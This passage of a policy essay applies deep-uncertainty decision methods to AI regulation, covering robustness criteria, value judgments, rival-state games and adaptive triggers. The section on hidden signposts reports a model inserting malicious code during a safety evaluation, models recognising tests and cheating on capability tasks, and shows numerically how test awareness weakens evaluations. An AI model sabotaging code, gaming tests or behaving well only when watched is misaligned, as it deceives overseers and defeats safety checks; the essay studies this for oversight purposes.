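The likelihood needed to justify a safety measure also depends on the value assigned to a human life. In the extinction example, each life counted as €1 million, and the forecasting experts rejected a measure that would remove 0.1 percent of the risk because their median estimate of 0.38 percent was below the 1.25 percent needed. At €10 million a life, the likelihood needed falls to 0.125 percent, so they would adopt the measure without changing their beliefs about AI.

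Deep-uncertainty studies contain many value judgments, most of them harder to spot than a price. Analysts make one when they choose a robustness criterion and another when they decide which futures to include. Critics object that readers may think the winning policy follows from the evidence alone, when it depends partly on what the analysts care about.

### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose a government is choosing between three ways to regulate advanced AI, and everyone involved accepts the invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100.

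| | Plateau | Steady growth | Takeoff | Lowest score | Largest regret | Futures at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| Staged rules | 70 | 55 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Strict licensing has the best worst case, with a lowest score of 40. Staged rules have the smallest maximum regret because they are never more than 20 points behind the best policy, while strict licensing falls 50 points behind in Plateau and light rules fall 45 behind in Takeoff. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 60, the choice is light rules, which reach the threshold in two futures. Three officials who agree on every score can therefore recommend three different policies if each uses a different criterion.

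The weighted-extremes criterion alone can select any of the three policies, depending on the weight given to the best result. It selects strict licensing if that weight is below one-third, staged rules if it is between one-third and 0.6, and light rules if it is higher. The weight expresses the decision maker's optimism, so research on AI can't determine the right value.

Moving the threshold has a similar effect. At 40, only strict licensing passes in all three futures. Staged rules have the smallest maximum regret and the highest average score (52, against 50 for light rules and 45 for strict licensing), but they don't win outright at any threshold. Counting passes treats a near miss as a complete failure, so at a threshold of 60, staged rules get no more credit for scoring 55 in Steady growth than light rules get for scoring 0 in Takeoff.

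### How the choice of futures acts as a weight

At a threshold of 45, each policy passes in two of the three futures. Suppose the scenario writers split Takeoff into two futures, one where a single company is far ahead and one where several are level, and every policy scores the same in both as it did in Takeoff. Strict licensing then wins because it passes in three of the four futures and the others pass in two. If the writers had split Plateau instead, light and staged rules would pass in three of the four and strict licensing in two. Neither split adds evidence about AI or the policies.

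Averages shift in the same way. Light rules overtake staged rules if Plateau counts twice (60 against 56), and strict licensing overtakes staged rules if Takeoff counts three times (45 against 43). One can read these weights as hidden probabilities, like those in robust satisficing. But they may also express the writers' priorities rather than their beliefs. Writers may give a future more weight because it would be the worst, because their readers keep asking about it, or because it is easier to describe.

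Duplicating a future doesn't change which option has the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret, but leaving one out can. If Takeoff is left out, light rules score highest in both remaining futures, so they rank first under either criterion. If Plateau is left out, the option with the smallest maximum regret changes from staged rules to strict licensing.

Progress is slow in one of the five AI futures published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and in two of the five published by the UK's GO-Science. A policy that fails only when progress is slow would therefore pass in four of the CFG futures but in three of the GO-Science futures.

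### When the criterion matters

The invented scores make the criteria disagree as much as possible. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compared ten criteria in three cases of water supply and flood protection to find out how often they disagree in practice. The cases were the water system of southern Adelaide in Australia (72 options, 125 scenarios), Lake Como in Italy (19 options, 28 scenarios) and a hypothetical river resembling part of the Rhine delta (11 options, 3,000 scenarios). The table gives the percentage of pairs of options that two criteria ranked in the same order.

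| Criteria compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Rhine, flood damage | Rhine, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case and smallest maximum regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Best worst case and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Smallest maximum regret and equal weights | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Best worst case and best possible case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

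In most of these comparisons, the choice of criterion made little difference. Even the most pessimistic and most optimistic criteria agreed on 95 percent of pairs when the measure was flood damage on the Rhine. The low figures for Adelaide come largely from ties. In their worst scenario, many options failed to meet demand in any year, so best worst case ranked them as equal, while other criteria could still rank one above another. The same could happen in a study of AI if the ensemble includes a future where people lose control of AI and die out under every policy. Best worst case would then rank all the policies as equal.

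McPhail and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each criterion into three steps. The analyst decides what to take from each future (the result, the regret, or whether the policy passed a threshold), then which futures to use, and finally how to combine the numbers. Criteria that share these steps tend to agree, and the last step matters most. Some criteria measure how much the results vary instead of how good they are, and in Adelaide one of these agreed with most of the others on only about a tenth of the pairs. People may therefore call opposite choices "robust" depending on whether they want steady results or good ones.

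Whether the criteria agree also depends on the policies being compared. If one policy dominates the others, as early release did over the long term in RAND's vehicle study, no criterion that compares the level of results will rank it below them. The choice of criterion matters most when each policy does best in a different future, as in the invented example.

An analyst can find out whether the choice of criterion changes which policy looks best by trying several criteria. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, recommend this after testing five criteria on a policy for making the European energy system more sustainable. They found it especially useful to show a policy's average result separately from how widely its results vary. The parties need to agree on a criterion only if reasonable criteria favor different policies, and in that case they know that they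 are arguing about values.

McPhail and colleagues also advise that a threshold criterion suits a hard requirement, such as keeping a city supplied with water, while regret suits a decision maker who worries about paying for more than was needed. They suggest giving more attention to the worst futures when failure would be severe, though this depends on the decision maker's values. A demanding threshold can favor a risky policy, although they associate it with caution. In the invented example, the riskiest policy, light rules, ranks first under the demanding threshold of 60 because a score of 0 counts no worse than a score of 59.

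### What to measure and whose losses to count

Analysts have to decide what counts as a good result before they can score a policy. RAND's vehicle study counted road deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for a wider comparison that includes major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. It also mentions other standards a regulator could adopt, such as comparing automated cars only with sober drivers, or allowing no crashes that are the car's fault. Under the last standard, a car 10 percent safer than the average driver would fail if it caused a single crash.

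Some critics reject the idea that a lower death toll is automatically good. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) blames the car industry for this idea and argues that it leads people to accept the remaining deaths. This argument does little to help a regulator choose between two release dates, since people will die under both. It better supports Bailey and Erickson's case for other ways of making roads safe.

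Others question whether every death should count equally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that people often give too much weight to the risk of dying in a nuclear accident and too little to the risk of dying in traffic, and that they may refuse a net gain in safety if it brings a particularly frightening danger. An analyst who counts all deaths equally overrules these preferences, but one who follows them might delay a life-saving technology because the few deaths it causes are frightening. Both choices are defensible, and crash data can't show which is better.

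Koopman and Widen explicitly direct their criticism of net death counts at Kalra and Groves. They describe cases where a lower total hides a greater danger to one group. They also describe a case where pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent but the remaining deaths would still cause outrage, because each is caused by an automated car rolling through a stop sign. The European Commission report they cite also suggests that automated cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

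Early release may also move risk from future road users to present ones. In the documentation of their model, Kalra and Groves ask how to trade small short-term risks against larger long-term gains. Adding up deaths over several decades treats a death today and a death in 2060 as equally bad. Koopman and Widen ask what discount rate should apply to the later benefits.

Suppose early release causes 1,000 extra deaths now and prevents 3,000 deaths in 30 years. If all deaths count equally, early release saves a net 2,000 lives. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, however, the 3,000 later deaths count as only about 690, so waiting is better. The two options break even at a rate of about 3.7 percent. The choice of discount rate matters only in futures where early release increases deaths at first, which were a minority of the futures in RAND's study.

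The European report is narrower about whose losses count. According to the CFG methodology, an option had to contribute to "Europe's position" in several futures to reach the final list. A threat to withhold chip-making equipment could pass this test by giving Europe leverage, even if it made the rest of the world worse off. So could a reform that moved investment from small member states to large ones, as long as Europe as a whole gained. A European think tank can reasonably put Europe first, but readers outside Europe or in small member states may want to know how the options would rank by another measure.

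Climate planners have studied such differences more systematically. Jafino, Kwakkel and Taebi (2021), in *Enabling assessment of distributive justice through models for climate change planning*, review ways to model how gains and losses fall on different people. In a case study of Vietnam's Mekong Delta, Jafino, Kwakkel and Klijn (2022), in *Evaluating the distributional fairness of alternative adaptation policies*, ranked six policies by seven moral principles across an ensemble of scenarios. These included the utilitarian principle (total benefit), a sufficientarian principle (whether everyone has enough) and an envy-free principle (whether anyone would prefer another group's share).

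Under the baseline scenario, the principles produced different rankings, but most put the same policy first, so people with different ideas of fairness could have agreed on what to do. The utilitarian ranking changed least across scenarios. This is convenient for analysts, who like results that hold across an ensemble, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily a fair one. Choosing a principle for its stability would mean deciding a moral question on technical grounds.

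### Putting deaths and growth on one scale

A single score, like those in the invented example, requires an exchange rate between different kinds of gain and loss. Suppose light rules would add €100 billion to economic output compared with strict licensing and lead to 5,000 more deaths. Light rules come out €50 billion ahead if preventing a death is worth €10 million, but €50 billion behind if it is worth €30 million. The ranking changes at €20 million, and economists can't derive the value of preventing a death from a model of AI.

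RAND's vehicle study avoids the problem by counting only deaths, but this gives no weight to anything else, including injuries, travel time and the independence a driverless car could give a blind person. Kalra and Groves did not treat deaths as the only consideration in releasing the cars. RAND's summary lists liability, insurance, privacy, cybersecurity and ethical concerns among the other issues that will affect when they go on sale.

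CFG wants to secure both Europe's prosperity and its democratic values, so its evaluators had to weigh several aims. They rated each option's effect in a given future with a word such as "critical" or "valuable". A reader can't tell from the word how much prosperity an evaluator would give up for more security, or whether all seven evaluators would have made the same trade.

### Setting up the decision

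Analysts have much of their influence before any calculation. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) argues that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in setting up the decision. Somebody has to list the possible actions, divide the future into cases and describe the results before a criterion can compare the actions.

Choosing a threshold is one such value judgment. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's reservoirs in which success meant at least a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. This let the analysts divide all future climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough. The division is easy to understand, but it treats a system that is 90 percent reliable the same as one that is 30 percent reliable. CFG also used a threshold when it flagged options as controversial only if three evaluators objected, so an option could go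 unflagged even if two evaluators feared it would backfire. If one objection had been enough, more options might have been flagged.

The policy that analysts start from also shapes which scenarios they find. In a Californian study of water demand, analysts considered 24 strategies and 16 uncertain factors. Their base case was the strategy that looked best under the official projections, and they searched for conditions in which it did much worse than the alternatives. They found two such scenarios, one with rapid growth in demand and one in which the strategy provided more supply than people needed. Together these contained 75 percent of the base case's failures. As Helgeson points out, scenarios that show the weaknesses of one policy may be less suitable for judging the others.

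An AI study could have the same bias. If analysts start with the EU's current law, they will find the futures in which that law fails, such as one where small models become dangerous. If they start with an international pause, they will probably find futures where a country cheats or where the delay leads to many deaths. Helgeson says analysts can answer the charge of bias by repeating the search with another policy as the base case. This gives decision makers several views of the problem, but it takes more work and leaves them without a single picture on which to base the final choice.

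Judgments about which futures are plausible have similar effects. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, call CFG's five scenarios "plausible futures". By CFG's account, the team chose the factors behind them through its own foresight experience and several rounds of discussion. How likely a future must be to count as plausible is partly a value judgment, because it depends on which mistake someone wants to avoid. If two people think a catastrophe equally unlikely, the one who fears being unprepared will keep it on the list, while the one who fears wasting money on remote dangers will remove it.

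Of these criticisms, only those about automated vehicles come from people writing about AI. McPhail and colleagues and the justice researchers studied water and climate, and Helgeson's examples also include an airport. Their logical points still apply to AI, because splitting a future in two has the same effect on a count whatever the futures describe. But their measurements don't, so the high agreement between criteria at Lake Como is no reason to expect them to agree about AI licences, whose results probably differ much more between a plateau and a takeoff.

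### Whether expected value avoids the problem

Defenders of deep-uncertainty methods can reply that maximising expected value also requires value judgments. Anyone who does so must decide what to measure, whose losses to count, how to compare deaths with growth and how much to discount the future. They must also combine all the outcomes into one number, whereas an RDM study can report several measures separately.

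In the invented example, staged rules have the highest expected value if the three futures are equally likely, but their lead over light rules is less than two points. Light rules would have the highest expected value if they scored 6 in Takeoff instead of 0. Two people could agree on what would happen under light rules in that future and still disagree about whether the outcome deserves a 0 or a 6. Raising the score to 6 would not change which option has the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret.

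This reply shows that a government can't escape value judgments by changing methods, but it doesn't excuse a study that leaves them unstated. Expected value has one advantage here, because its users can't choose among half a dozen criteria after seeing the results. An RDM team can remove most of that advantage by choosing its criterion in advance and explaining the choice.

### Keeping the measures separate

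Analysts can also leave the measures separate. They then keep all the Pareto-optimal policies (those that no other policy matches on every measure and beats on at least one), as Reddel proposes, and let the decision makers choose. A minister would see that light rules bring €100 billion more output and 5,000 more deaths, and would have to decide openly whether to accept that trade-off.

Keeping objectives separate doesn't remove every hidden judgment, as Helgeson shows with a study of four reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam. The analysts kept hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi separate. But they still had to summarise each one over 1,000 simulations, and in one version they judged every operating plan by its tenth-worst result. Slightly different ways of setting up the problem led to very different lists of surviving plans. Adding measures also makes the choice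 harder, because a policy that was worse than another on every existing measure may be better on the new one and return to the list.

The AI cases have made limited use of this approach. CFG rated tractability separately, so a reader who cares little about today's politics can ignore it, but CFG did not separate the benefits within each future. RAND had only one measure and so nothing to combine, though it could have reported deaths separately for car occupants, pedestrians and cyclists.

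### Letting stakeholders set the measures

The remaining reply is that the people affected can choose the measures, thresholds and futures. *Justice and equity in climate change adaptation* (2024) distinguishes three things such a process has to get right: who gains and who bears the burdens, who takes part and how, and whose values count. A workshop that invites everyone can still fail on the last if the organisers have already decided to measure only deaths or only growth, because participants with other concerns can speak but can't change the result.

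Participation can help people agree on a policy when they disagree about the criterion. Suppose a workshop on the three invented policies has equal numbers of people who favour best worst case, smallest maximum regret and a threshold of 60. Each group has a different favourite, so a single vote on all three policies ends in a tie. If the participants vote on two policies at a time, staged rules beat both strict licensing and light rules by two groups to one, so the participants can adopt staged rules without settling which criterion is right. However, if one group holds more than half the seats, its favourite wins every vote, so the organisers can influence the policy by choosing whom to invite.

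Some of the people with the most to lose can't attend a workshop. A workshop on automated vehicles can include cyclists but not the people who will be on the roads in 2060, and a European workshop seldom includes workers in other countries. Analysts still have to decide how to represent them. Participants may also want something the analysts consider unjust, such as moving a risk onto a neighbouring town.

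Users of RAND's online explorer for automated vehicles can change the assumptions but not the outcome measure, which is always the number of road deaths. They therefore can't use it to examine injuries or the risk to pedestrians. RAND's summary doesn't mention anyone outside the research team helping to choose the measure.

Outside experts commented on CFG's draft scenarios, but only CFG staff evaluated the policies. CFG has published its list and invites policymakers and practitioners to test the ideas. Their comments can improve the next edition, but the choice of measure has already shaped which options made the list.

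In another, larger European exercise, the Brussels think tank CEPS gathered 21 experts and stakeholders to explore AI's effects on innovation and jobs by 2045 (Kyosovska and Crichton Miller, 2026). The method includes backcasting, so participants have to discuss what outcomes they want before they discuss policy. Twenty-one invited people are likely to notice more conflicting interests than seven colleagues at one organisation, though they can't speak for Europe's workers. GO-Science's stress tests also encourage participants to notice conflicting interests by having them consider who would gain and lose.

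CFG could go further, without building a simulation, by inviting trade unions, small companies, consumer groups and people from outside the EU to score the longlist separately. Each group would give every option a number for prosperity, security and safety in each future. CFG could then publish the scores by group and apply several criteria to them. An option that ranked near the top for every group under every criterion would have a much better claim to be robust. Where an option's rank depended on the group, governments would know whose interests they were favouring by adopting it.

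## Fast, strategic and irreversible developments

A policy chosen with deep-uncertainty methods can fail even if everyone affected has agreed on the measures and the criterion, because the methods were developed for a particular kind of problem. They have mostly been used in water, climate and transport planning. In those fields, conditions usually change over years, rainfall does not depend on what a water agency builds, and an agency that runs short can add storage later. The southern California agency relied on all three of these facts when it decided to check its plan every five years.

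AI may develop faster than governments can respond, rivals and AI systems may react to the plan, and the first serious failure may be permanent. Planners in older fields have faced each of these problems. Flash floods are fast, terrorists choose targets according to the defences, and a melted ice sheet won't return within any planning period. Planners who face only one of these problems can usually work around it. Engineers can use what they learn from one flood to prepare for the next, and an ice sheet melts slowly enough for governments to act on early measurements. These workarounds may not be available if AI combines all three problems.

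### Signals that come too late

An adaptive plan's trigger must fire at least one lead time before the harm begins. The lead-time formula for company safety policies ensures this only if the doubling time stays steady, but the doubling time could shrink if AI systems take over AI research.

Suppose the next doubling of capability takes 3.6 months, the pace METR measured in late 2026, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. A company that sets its trigger five doublings below the danger level gets 12 months' warning if its models reach the trigger today, but only 4 months if they reach it five doublings from now. On these assumptions, capability would pass any level within 18 months, so a law that takes two years to pass and enforce would come too late. Physical limits would slow real progress at some point, but perhaps not before it had passed the danger level.

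Specialists disagree about how likely this is. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal warns that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI doubts the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

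Others accept that capabilities may improve quickly but expect the effects to arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon the effects arrive. Driverless cars support this view, since Waymo's cars still account for a tiny share of American driving despite their safety record. Where harm depends on adoption, as with most job losses, governments get some warning after a capability appears and before its effects do.

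Other harms can spread without anyone choosing to adopt the technology. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, describes how the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The attackers used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed the fix. Slow institutions delayed the defence but not the attack, so slow adoption is a good reason to watch and wait on employment policy but a poor one on cyberattacks.

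A government that takes fast AI progress seriously can sort its responses by how long they take to set up. It can leave those that take days, such as restricting access to a model, until the trigger is reached. Anything that takes longer than the shortest plausible warning has to be in place beforehand, including secure data centres, staff who can evaluate models, and the legal power to act. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend building circuit breakers, ways to shut down models, and systems that distribute software fixes quickly. They want AI safety institutes to have a formal, funded role in responding to crises. Some of the spending on these preparations will turn out to be unnecessary.

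### A rival that reacts

An RDM study can include a rival's behaviour among the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control. It then tests a policy in some futures where the rival cooperates and others where it doesn't. This works for rainfall, which doesn't depend on the policy, but a rival may choose its behaviour in response to the policy.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models this as a game between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other.

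The invented scores below have the same structure. The first number in each cell is the American score and the second is the Chinese one. Each score combines growth with advantage over the rival.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| United States sabotages | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

An American analyst who treats China's behaviour as two fixed futures will find that sabotage scores higher than cooperation in both (8 against 6 if China cooperates, and 3 against 1 if it sabotages). Sabotage therefore dominates, as early release of automated vehicles did in RAND's long-term futures, and it has zero regret and the best worst case. But a Chinese analyst using the same method will also recommend sabotage, and each country will then get 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both cooperated. If China waits to see what the United States does and responds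 in kind, the ranking reverses, because the United States then gets 6 from cooperation and 3 from sabotage.

The analyst mistakenly considers only policies that take China's choice as given. In a single round, the United States can't do better by cooperating unilaterally. It needs a policy that changes what China does, such as an agreement with inspections, but an analysis that uses futures that stay the same whatever the policy leaves out this benefit.

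The first three complications Root adds make competition worse: "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The result for repeated play is less obvious, because repetition can also support cooperation by letting players punish a cheat. With the scores above, if China answered any sabotage by sabotaging in every later round, the United States would do better to cooperate as long as it valued each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before. If a wonder weapon raised the saboteur's score from 8 to 12, that threshold would rise to 67 percent. A weapon that might end the contest would also leave fewer rounds in which to punish sabotage.

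In Root's last model, risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation accumulate and threaten both countries, which could make cooperation possible. Suppose any sabotage now lowers each country's payoff by 3 points because of these shared risks. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by cooperating. If its rival sabotages, it gets −2 by cooperating and 0 by sabotaging too, so each country does best by matching the other's choice.

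Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. They say the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race, including that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply a high risk of war and loss of control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

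Even in a trust dilemma, cautious criteria can lead to the worse outcome. With the revised scores, sabotage still has the better worst case (0 against −2) and the smaller maximum regret (1 against 2). Two governments that follow either criterion would therefore fail to reach an agreement that both prefer and neither would want to break. A government that maximises expected value would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes providing that assurance through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other.

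Root's models show that a ranking of policies based on fixed futures is unreliable when a rival can respond. They don't establish that either sabotage or restraint is the robust policy, because whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how large they believe the shared risk to be. Nobody has measured that risk, and the two governments may disagree about its size.

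### Hidden signposts and gamed triggers

An adaptive plan also needs observable signposts. A reservoir's level is easy to check, but Segal notes that insight into the strengths and weaknesses of AI models lies mainly with the companies that build them. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about capabilities and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. They add that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

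Secrecy reduces the time governments have to respond. If a company keeps a model internal for six months before announcing what it can do, a government that needs nine months to respond has lost most of its warning. Outsiders can watch chip purchases or electricity use, but these are only rough indicators of what a model can do. For some developments, even the company may not recognise the signs. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold for AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable", which makes it a bad trigger even for a government with full access.

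Publishing a trigger creates a different problem, because people can adjust their behaviour to it. Under international rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators score banks by their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. A bank just below the threshold has a reason to stay there. This may be partly desirable, since a smaller, simpler bank does less damage if it fails. But an AI developer might stay below a threshold without reducing the danger, for example by withholding its strongest model from a test. A rival state could also set off a trigger on purpose if it knew the response would pause American development.

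Publishing thresholds also has advantages. A threshold can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and both sides would have to know Wagman's shared warning signs. One compromise is to publish which dangerous ability would trigger a response and what the response would be, but keep the specific test questions secret and change them often.

That compromise works less well if the AI system can recognise a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested several models in simulations of such situations. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less, but they also noted more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. AISI's researchers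 therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Evaluations could be much weaker signposts if models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose an unsafe model attacks in 40 percent of test runs when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If it never recognises a test, its chance of behaving well in all ten runs is 0.6 percent, so ten clean runs are strong evidence of safety. If it recognises nine tests in ten, that chance rises to 66 percent, and ten clean runs are only weak evidence. Developers therefore need to measure how much awareness changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's report on its latest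 Mythos model offers little or no estimate of this.

Tests can also overstate the danger a model poses. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. Capability tests can overstate what a model can do if it exploits a flaw in the task instead of solving it. AISI found that every model it tested for such cheating attempted it. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. An adaptive plan could then start a response as soon as a test gives a bad result, and require more than a good result to cancel it.

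### Options that close either way

Adaptive planning relies on learning from failures and correcting the plan. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to correct it. Lesser outcomes could be permanent too, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights or a seizure of power by a small group with control of advanced AI. To prepare for irreversible outcomes, a government has to learn from near misses, simulations and smaller failures, though a near miss mostly helps against similar dangers. AISI used the Mythos 5 incident, which caused no real-world harm, to improve the security and monitoring of its tests.

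Keeping options open is a natural response to irreversibility and one aim of RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, but acting early and waiting can each close options. If a government waits to restrict AI, developers may have published model weights by the time it acts, or hospitals and banks may depend on systems it would like to withdraw. If it restricts AI early, a less careful rival might gain a lasting lead. Researchers and companies might move abroad for good, and patients may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure sooner. The restrictions might also stay in force after the danger has passed.

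Slowing AGI development might also prolong a dangerous period, if the ambiguous stage before AGI is riskier than the race itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, considers which of the two poses the greatest risks. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable.

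Suppose officials will know in two years whether a new class of models is dangerous, but must decide now whether developers may publish the weights. If they allow publication and the models are dangerous, the harm is 100 and can't be undone. If they ban publication and the models prove safe, they can lift the ban, but by then the country may have lost up to 50 in benefits and departed companies. The ban has the smaller maximum regret and keeps the more important option open. Now suppose a foreign developer will publish equally capable weights whatever the officials decide. Any harm then happens with or without the ban, so the country could lose up to 50 without preventing it. Officials following the rule "keep options open" would seem to have reason to ban publication in both cases, even though the ban preserves a real option only in the first.

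Officials therefore have to compare which options each choice would close off, how likely that is and how bad it would be, which brings back the disputes about probabilities and values. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can build a society where humans coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency only if rival powers remain stable enough to allow it. A government could use the same reasoning to set priorities, first protecting the options on which others depend. It would then give high priority to avoiding a major war, but perhaps not to a lead of a few months.

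### Which replies help with which condition

Defenders of the methods can reply that planners can model adversaries, set conservative triggers, authorise responses in advance, and use crises to pass measures that could not have passed before. Each of these steps helps with some of the three conditions.

| Reply | Fast | Strategic | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model adversaries | No | Yes, if the modelled reactions are realistic | No |
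| Set conservative triggers | Yes, for dangers someone can measure | Partly: less reliance on perfect signals, but still open to gaming | Yes, if the response itself can be undone |
| Authorise responses in advance | Yes, by shortening the decision | Partly: can deter a rival or be provoked by one | Yes, if the response prevents the first failure |
| Use crises as political windows | Rarely | Partly: can end a deadlock | No, if the first crisis is the final one |

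To model an adversary in an RDM study, analysts move its behaviour from the X row to the R row, as a rule for how it reacts. They can then vary that rule across the ensemble. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is a possible starting point. In its game, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

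Their basic game assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. An exploratory study should relax this assumption first, since American officials in RAND's exercises couldn't agree on the first-mover advantage. Analysts could run thousands of pairs of beliefs and search for those under which an agreement collapses. They would still have to invent rules for how each country reacts, as in the earlier race models. A rule for an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would be even harder to write.

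Conservative triggers are the best way to handle uncertain measurements and permanent harm, because they start a response before the danger is confirmed. But a country that pauses at the first sign of danger may fall behind one that doesn't.

Advance authorisation shortens the lead time by letting officials decide on a response before it is needed. If detection takes two weeks, a decision three months and the response one month, deciding beforehand cuts the total from four and a half months to six weeks. During WannaCry, some NHS trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not come early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions for using emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability. Automatic responses can do damage when the alarm is false or a rival has triggered it deliberately. A sensible rule would let officials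 immediately take measures they can reverse within days, such as cutting a model's network access, but require a fresh decision for anything permanent.

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible now, but that a crisis could open a political window for them by making inaction too damaging. Such windows close as attention shifts. The three main crises they examine had very different results. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, through mechanisms that experts understood, and governments could work through existing central banks and the G20. They agreed on new capital rules and created the Financial Stability Board. The WannaCry cyberattack led Britain to centralise its response to such attacks but produced little international governance. COVID-19 killed millions but did not lead to a robust system for handling similar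 crises, partly because countries disputed its origin and expertise became politicised.

Three cases, chosen for their variety, can't establish which conditions matter most. If the pattern holds, though, a failure that disables banks in America, Europe and China on the same day might lead to an agreement. An attack of unknown origin, like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, would more likely lead to accusations. Having a draft agreement ready would also matter. The United States had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before countries were willing to adopt one in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI treaties drafted in advance too, with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. Countries that stay out of the drafting may have rules imposed on them, as many poorer economies did after 2008.
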